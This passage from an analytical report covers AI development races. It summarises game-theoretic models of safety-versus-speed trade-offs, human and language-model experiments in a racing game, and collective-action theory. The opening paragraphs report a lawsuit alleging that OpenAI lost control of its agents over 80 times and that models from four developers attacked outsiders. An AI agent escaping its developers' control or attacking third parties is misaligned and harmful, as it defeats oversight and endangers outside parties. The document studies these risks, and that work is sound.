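Companies also disclose different amounts. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to the state's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has made public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases, at most about a third of the alleged total. IBTimes UK points out that losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that the agent carried out a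 successful attack, and that no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

OpenAI may have the longest list of reported incidents partly because investigators have looked at it more closely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that month (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the same problem had affected other clients. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models are breaking out more often, or only that more companies have started to check.

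## Does competition among a few developers make disaster more likely?

Irregular's chief executive partly blamed time pressure, which is common in a race, for the error that let models from four rival developers attack outsiders. The earlier calculations of total risk gave each actor a fixed chance of causing a disaster, but in a race that chance can depend on how many rivals the actor has, how close they are and how much it would mind losing.

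### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

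The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that closes only a tenth of the gap between the best possible team and the worst. If µ is 0.5, the worst team can overtake the best by dropping its precautions while the best keeps its own.

Each team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

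Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In equilibrium, every team chooses the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and an equally safe rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is (ε/µ) × se. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team wins with probability 1/n and disaster is then more likely by ε. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

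With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A new rival doesn't change how much a team gains by cutting a corner, but it makes each team less likely to win, so each gives less weight to a disaster that its own AI might cause. In this formula, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so four teams with e = 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with e = 1.

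Cutting corners doesn't change who wins, because every team cuts by the same amount and the most capable one still comes first, as it would if they all took full precautions. In the example with two teams, it lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25 without making either more likely to win.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x beats its n − 1 rivals with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gains against losses as before gives s = x/A, where A = e(n − 1) + 1, and teams with a capability of A or more take full precautions. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a total risk of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)A) if µ is below A, and Aⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

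If everyone's capability is public, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its payoff would equal that safety level. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up has no incentive to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions. The average risk over all possible leads is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

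The table shows the risk that these formulas give.

| µ | e | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Information adds danger because some teams learn that they have a reason to take fewer precautions. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability both take full precautions. If each learns only its own capability, the winner takes a risk only when both capabilities are below 1.5, which happens 14% of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes a risk whenever its lead is below 0.5, even if both teams are very capable. This happens 23% of the time. With five teams, the top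 two are usually closer together, so the leader takes a risk 49% of the time.

Making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When µ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk of disaster if all capabilities are public, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. With public information, a weak team may learn that its rival is even weaker and that it has room to take some precautions.

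### When extra teams lower the risk

In one case in the table, more teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% at µ = 4, but raises it from 19% to 44% at µ = 2.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that the best of many teams is less likely to be weak. This holds if the threshold for weakness is fixed, but extra rivals also raise the capability below which a team takes risks, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. At µ = 4, the winner takes some risk more often with five teams (24% of the time) than with two (14%). The overall chance of disaster is still lower with five teams, because a winner below the threshold is usually close to it and takes only a small risk. When the winner takes a risk, the average chance of disaster is one in six with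 five teams and one in three with two.

The benefit doesn't last as the field grows. In the same example, the risk is about 3.1% with three or four teams, 4.0% with five, 6.4% with six and 34% with ten. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is usually to encourage mergers, and that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

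### Closer contests and dangerous losers

These results depend on several strong assumptions. The teams choose only once, so they can't reward each other's restraint or attack a rival that is about to win. Every team has the same enmity towards every other. The highest score wins for certain, however small the margin, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes the last two assumptions in a race between two actors. It adds a measure of how decisive the race is, defined as how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A slight lead might raise that chance from 50% to 55% if progress depends heavily on luck, or to nearly 100% if it doesn't. In the model, more decisive races are usually at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners does more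 to improve the chance of winning.

Public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a tiny lead can settle it. Actors who learn that they are close together take more risks, and those who learn that they are far apart take fewer. In a less decisive race, the second effect is stronger. Actors who know only their own capability can't tell how far apart they are, so they keep taking risks.

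Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. If the winner's safety is 0.8, the loser's is 0.4 and both count equally, the risk is 40%, compared with 20% if only the winner counts. Losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and each side has a reason to rely on the other's precautions. The incidents of 2026 support this version of the model, since systems from four developers attacked outsiders while all four were still competing.

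Emery and colleagues use the first nuclear bomb as a historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a test might set fire to the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations. They think the government put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the US project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, so better information about a rival may not be enough to stop a race that is already under way.

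### Moving resources from safety to speed

Precautions also use money, people and computing power that a developer could use to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, together they devote more to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

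They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe.

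In an invented example, success is worth 50 to the winner, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. Each racing firm is equally likely to win. If two firms race and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each expects 0.9 × 50/2 − 10 = 12.5. If four firms race and the chance is 20%, each expects 0.8 × 50/4 − 20 = −10. A firm that left while the others carried on at the same risk would expect −20, so it stays, although all four would prefer that nobody raced.

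This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that also bind their rivals. But it doesn't show that they sincerely want such rules, because a company that expected to profit from the race could make the same public statements.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can invest in both safety and development. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

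A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others. As in the later model, a second player creates a danger that a lone developer wouldn't face, but here further players make the group less reckless. The models therefore differ on the effect of adding a third or fourth competitor, which is the difference that matters most in an industry with about five leading companies.

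### A model with numbers attached

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between leading AI laboratories. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. More of this research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prospects of them all. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a valuable business and one also wins a commercial prize, which a laboratory is more likely to win the earlier it reaches the end of the period.

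Gan calculates how far the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, must fall for a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. For N laboratories, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly rate at which a laboratory discounts future income, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule set the same pace for all the laboratories, they would together accept the delay for a reduction of just r.

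With three laboratories, the required cut is 8.3% a month, or about two percentage points off a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it is only 0.25%. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the shared danger that its research creates. The other 7.5 points come from the prize, which is no reason to hurry under the common rule because no laboratory gains a lead by speeding up.

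| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

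The figures in the row for three racing laboratories are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes three laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows are calculated from these figures, so they would all change if the figures did. Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk.

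Changing how decisive the contest is affects the risk as much as changing the number of competitors. With three laboratories, halving κ gives a risk of 49%, slightly less than the table shows for two laboratories, and doubling it gives 81%, the same as for four or five. This agrees with Emery and colleagues' result, although Gan's model is very different.

The danger is harder to divide between the prize and the sharing of losses, because the two causes multiply each other and each one's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize's link to speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already had to count the full danger of its own research, removing that link would close only a further 39% of the original gap. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%, and the sharing of losses becomes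 the larger cause when averaged over the two orders.

The calibration fails if the starting risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of κ then makes three laboratories choose the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a rapid takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but someone who agreed with them couldn't use the table without changing other assumptions.

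The comparison between two, three and four laboratories also leaves out any danger that a newcomer itself brings. Gan divides a fixed amount of physical danger among the laboratories, so a newcomer affects the total only by changing how fast everyone goes. In another version, each laboratory adds its own danger. The prize then gives laboratories the most incentive to hurry when there are three of them, and less when there are more, because it becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to lose. Individual laboratories can then slow down as others join, as Polborn's result might suggest. The total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates, up to five laboratories, because there are more places where a catastrophe could start.

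Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less than it might, because competitors respond by doing more capability research. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows.

If every laboratory published its findings immediately, however, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. This is compatible with the warning from Armstrong and colleagues because the two models involve different kinds of information. News that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to hurry, whereas sharing discoveries removes the lead. Real publication would fall short of this ideal because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors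 can read whatever the others publish.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

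Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and the two shared it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table shows what two players could expect to earn in a race of average length (nine rounds), alongside how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

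| Maximum risk | Expected earnings each, if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings each, if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

At 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so the game isn't much of a dilemma. At 90%, two reckless players earn about an eighth as much as two careful ones, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe is tempting because, in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, choosing it just once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That raises a player's expected earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99.

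Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they raced. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for earlier moves and the players' backgrounds. The groups also took part at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

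The findings about competition come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after seeing these results. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This might mean that recklessness spreads between players, but the association shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance in a further analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

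The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

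### Private and shared losses

The rules may also have given participants who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe that they would not have in a dangerous race. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and earn about 3p more each time at no risk. Their choice of Unsafe therefore need not reflect a fear of losing.

In the models of AI races, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone. A participant in the experiment who chose Safe and lost kept a small amount of money whatever the winner had done. If the winner's setback had wiped out both players' earnings, that participant could have lost this money too. Choosing Safe while a rival took risks would then have been worth even less, so the experiment may understate the pressure to take risks.

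Shared losses could also make people more careful, since many would hesitate to ruin a stranger for £2. This experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger, but a version with shared setbacks would be easy to run. Imitating a company would be harder, because the people who choose its pace answer to investors and may not bear the losses. The players also saw each other's choices and progress after every round, so the game is closest to the case in which all capabilities are public. Real developers can hide how much they spend on safety.

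The experiment supports the modest claim that people will take large risks in a race even when both sides would do better by avoiding them. It can't show whether a few competitors are more dangerous than many, because every race had exactly two.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. The main comparison covers the first five rounds, with 60 records of play from each of seven models and 340 from people. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

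The models' behaviour varied less than people's, even where their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues grouped the records by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while most models kept to a few. Nearly every race by the two Claude models followed one of two patterns, each starting with both players choosing Safe. Simulations that replace people with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety in how people race, including the unusually reckless players who may matter most.

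The models may also have been unable to work out the consequences of their moves. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules were identical. It chose Unsafe in about a third of its moves under some stories and never under others. Pham and colleagues didn't report this full test for the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' rates of Unsafe play are weak evidence of how they would behave if they ran a company's research.

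Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, all of them language models. The rate of Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as they added competitors, and the pattern differed from model to model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which roughly fits the idea that fear of falling behind leads to risk-taking. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

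## Can a few powerful organisations restrain themselves?

In most race models, developers choose once and can't respond to each other, but real developers watch their rivals and can change course. Each might therefore slow down as long as the others do, which would make restraint a public good.

### Small groups and large members

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of which groups supply shared goods in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member will pay the whole cost of a shared good if its own share of the benefit is worth more than that cost. Suppose dredging a harbour costs £300,000 and is worth £1 million to the shipping companies that use it. If ten companies have equal traffic, each gains £100,000, so none will pay for the dredging alone. If one company has 40% of the traffic, it gains £400,000 and will pay for all the dredging, even if the other nine give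 nothing.

Olson concluded that small groups, and groups with one large member, supply shared goods more readily than large groups of equals. He also noticed that the large member contributes more than its share, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Groups with a few members and no dominant one may or may not succeed, because each member can see and respond to what the others do. In a large group nobody notices when one member doesn't contribute, so Olson thought such groups needed compulsion or private rewards.

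Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and found that larger members spent a larger share of their national income on defence. Later studies found that this pattern weakened from the late 1960s.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about group size. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that if a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to contain a few people keen or rich enough to provide it. Laboratory results also fit the claim poorly. In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Isaac, Walker and Williams found that groups of 40 and 100 people did at least as well as groups of 4 and 10 when each person's return on a contribution was the same.

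Olson's argument seems to suit AI because a handful of companies hold much of the capability, but it applies better to safety research than to caution. One rich developer could pay for research and publish it, just as one shipping company can dredge a harbour for everyone. It can't be careful on behalf of its rivals, though, so if any developer could cause a disaster, safety depends on the least careful one.

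### Groups that govern themselves

Olson's large groups fail because their members act separately. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource often make their own rules instead. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check this by counting cows.

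Ostrom found that the lasting systems had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and users who could help to change those rules. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for violations. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes cheaply. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found good support for Ostrom's principles.

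Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested self-government in the laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), groups of eight people drew on a shared resource that lost value if they overused it. Groups that couldn't talk earned only about a fifth of the greatest possible net return. Groups that could talk once and then chose their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths.

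Leading AI developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, know each other and can talk, although competition law may limit what they can agree on. They find it much harder to monitor each other, because they may not have released their most advanced models. They also have no agreed penalties. Törbel's villagers could respond to one extra cow with a small fine and learn from their mistakes, but developers may not get a second chance if the first serious violation causes a catastrophe.

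### When two firms can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. While the more advanced firm is above it, there is a risk at every moment of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

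A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). If α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. If both firms gain one unit, each firm's profit is multiplied by about 2.7.

Suppose g = 0.5, so that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If a firm at the threshold paces, advancing at speed g, then after one unit of time its capability is half a unit lower than if it had raced. Its log profit falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1 if it slows down alone. If its rival slows down too, the fall is only 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, because each firm gains from the other's restraint. Pacing also avoids the hazard. Expected profit is profit multiplied by the chance of survival, so the firm can compare the hazard directly with these losses.

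Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.5, but slowing down alone is worthwhile only if it is above 1. Only a firm in the lead can benefit from doing so, because the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead. The general formulas for the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) for slowing down together and (1 − g)α for slowing down alone. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

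The table applies the model to a hazard that is the same everywhere above the threshold, with a discount rate of 3. The values are for two firms that both start at the threshold, and are expressed per unit of their initial profit.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
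| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

When the risk is low, the threat of a race doesn't deter firms from breaking an agreement to hold back. A firm could promise to race forever if its rival broke the agreement, but at a hazard of 0.3 both firms would rather race anyway, and either can secure a payoff of at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other does. They might still slow down for short periods. Fudenberg and Koh show that even this is impossible when the firms start level at the threshold, but their result holds only if the firms discount the future more heavily than in this example.

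The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so the danger they create can be far too high for the public without being high enough to make them restrain themselves. Firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to cooperate.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each needs to expect the other to pace too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a leader at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.3448 if it races at once, so it has no reason to pace. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the leader's initial pacing would lead to permanent safety.

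Above the upper cutoff, universal racing breaks down because a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. This doesn't guarantee safety from every starting point, because capabilities already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause. Pausing is therefore attractive only if safety will catch up soon. With a constant hazard of 1.5, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.23 units of time, and would otherwise race. Firms that agree about the danger may therefore be unable to restrain themselves if they act late.

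Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because the firms give up less progress by pacing. The parameters are illustrative, and the model's unit of time isn't a year, so the cutoffs are not annual probabilities. The model also includes only two firms. A third firm that kept racing could take the lead and expose the others to the danger they had slowed down to avoid.

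### Why hidden models weaken restraint

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it once the rival starts racing too. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable.

In the example above, pacing can't survive even a very short delay if the hazard is below 0.5. At a hazard of 0.6, it survives delays of up to about 0.09 units of time, and at 0.9, delays of up to about 0.61. Above the upper cutoff of 1, it survives any delay.

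Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. The evaluators would help only if rival companies learned what they found. If they reported only to the company's own board, its rivals still could not tell whether it was cheating.

The result seems to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which public information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. But teams in that model choose only once, so they can't use the information to reward restraint or respond to cheating.

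### A race that catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment has a cost I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gets a prize V and, in the simplest case, the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D.

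The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. Suppose V = 20, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. A player therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting the rival deploy. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −194 and −200, and leading is still better by 6.

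Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes where players want to deploy first even though deployment has a negative expected value. In the example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

The race gets worse when players believe their own AI is safer than their rivals'. Suppose a player thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. If the player puts the loss from a catastrophe, D, at 100, deploying first is worth an extra 10 to it, because it expects to prevent a more dangerous deployment. This bonus grows with D, so the players who worry most about catastrophe may be the most eager to lead. Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

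### The assumption that separates the two models

The two models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Tan's comparison, a player that waits becomes the follower, its rival deploys, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for a time, and its rival may slow down in response.

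In a slightly changed version of Tan's example, the rival also waits with probability q, and if both wait, each gets 0. With D = 100, waiting is better than deploying if q is above 30%. With D = 1,000, q only has to be above 3%. A worse catastrophe now deters deployment, because waiting might prevent it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify the same assumption in arguments for an international race. They describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but doubt that any opponent is certain to do so, partly because each side's behaviour influences the other's.

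Tan's assumption fits the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing can stop it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a longer period in which firms can see and respond to each other's moves. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium in the range between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, so firms that expect each other to race could still end up in the situation Tan assumes.

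Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example with D = 100, the rush to deploy too early would disappear if the follower received 40% of the prize, or if an unsafe deployment brought the leader a private penalty of 200, twice the loss that each player suffers from a global catastrophe. He admits that nobody could post collateral that large. But in his formula, the penalty applies only if the AI proves unsafe, whereas his practical proposal would take the deposit from anyone who deploys without a safety certificate. Because that deposit would be lost in every such case, it would need to be only 40 in this example.

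Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, because it would change only the players' estimate of D. In the other model, such a disaster could help by convincing firms that the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all economically relevant tasks. In its model, a state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses does not risk losing control of its own AI. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the other state receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

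When one of two equally capable states races and the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time in the version of the model where the race is more predictable, and 68% of the time in the less predictable version. The table uses the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Chance that a racer beats an equal that pauses | Only racing is stable if C is | Either is stable if C is | Only pausing is stable if C is |
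|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 68% | Below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 82% | Below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | Above 5.9 |

The three ranges resemble Fudenberg and Koh's regions. Both states race when they think a catastrophe would do fairly little harm, and both pause when they think it would do enough harm. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

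When states are unequal, the stronger one can also pause while the weaker one races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose W = 1, C = 2, and one state would beat the other 88% of the time if they behaved alike. In the more predictable version, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state then races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful without making the race safe.

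The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading, because if both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the prize safely. The pause is closer to a race with full precautions than to a ban on superintelligence, which would give neither state the prize. The 15% risk is an assumption, and the states choose only once. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban.

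Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend has not been consistent.

### Experiments with a shared danger

Several experiments have tested whether small groups will make sacrifices to avoid a shared loss. They were about climate change, but powerful organisations face similar incentives. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students could put €0, €2 or €4 into their group's fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group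 kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay an equal share | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

The failures at 10% risk are rational, and they match Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint fails when risk is low. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because everyone would have been far better off if the group had succeeded. These groups raised about €113 on average, close to the target, so they paid most of the cost of safety and usually lost the rest of their money too.

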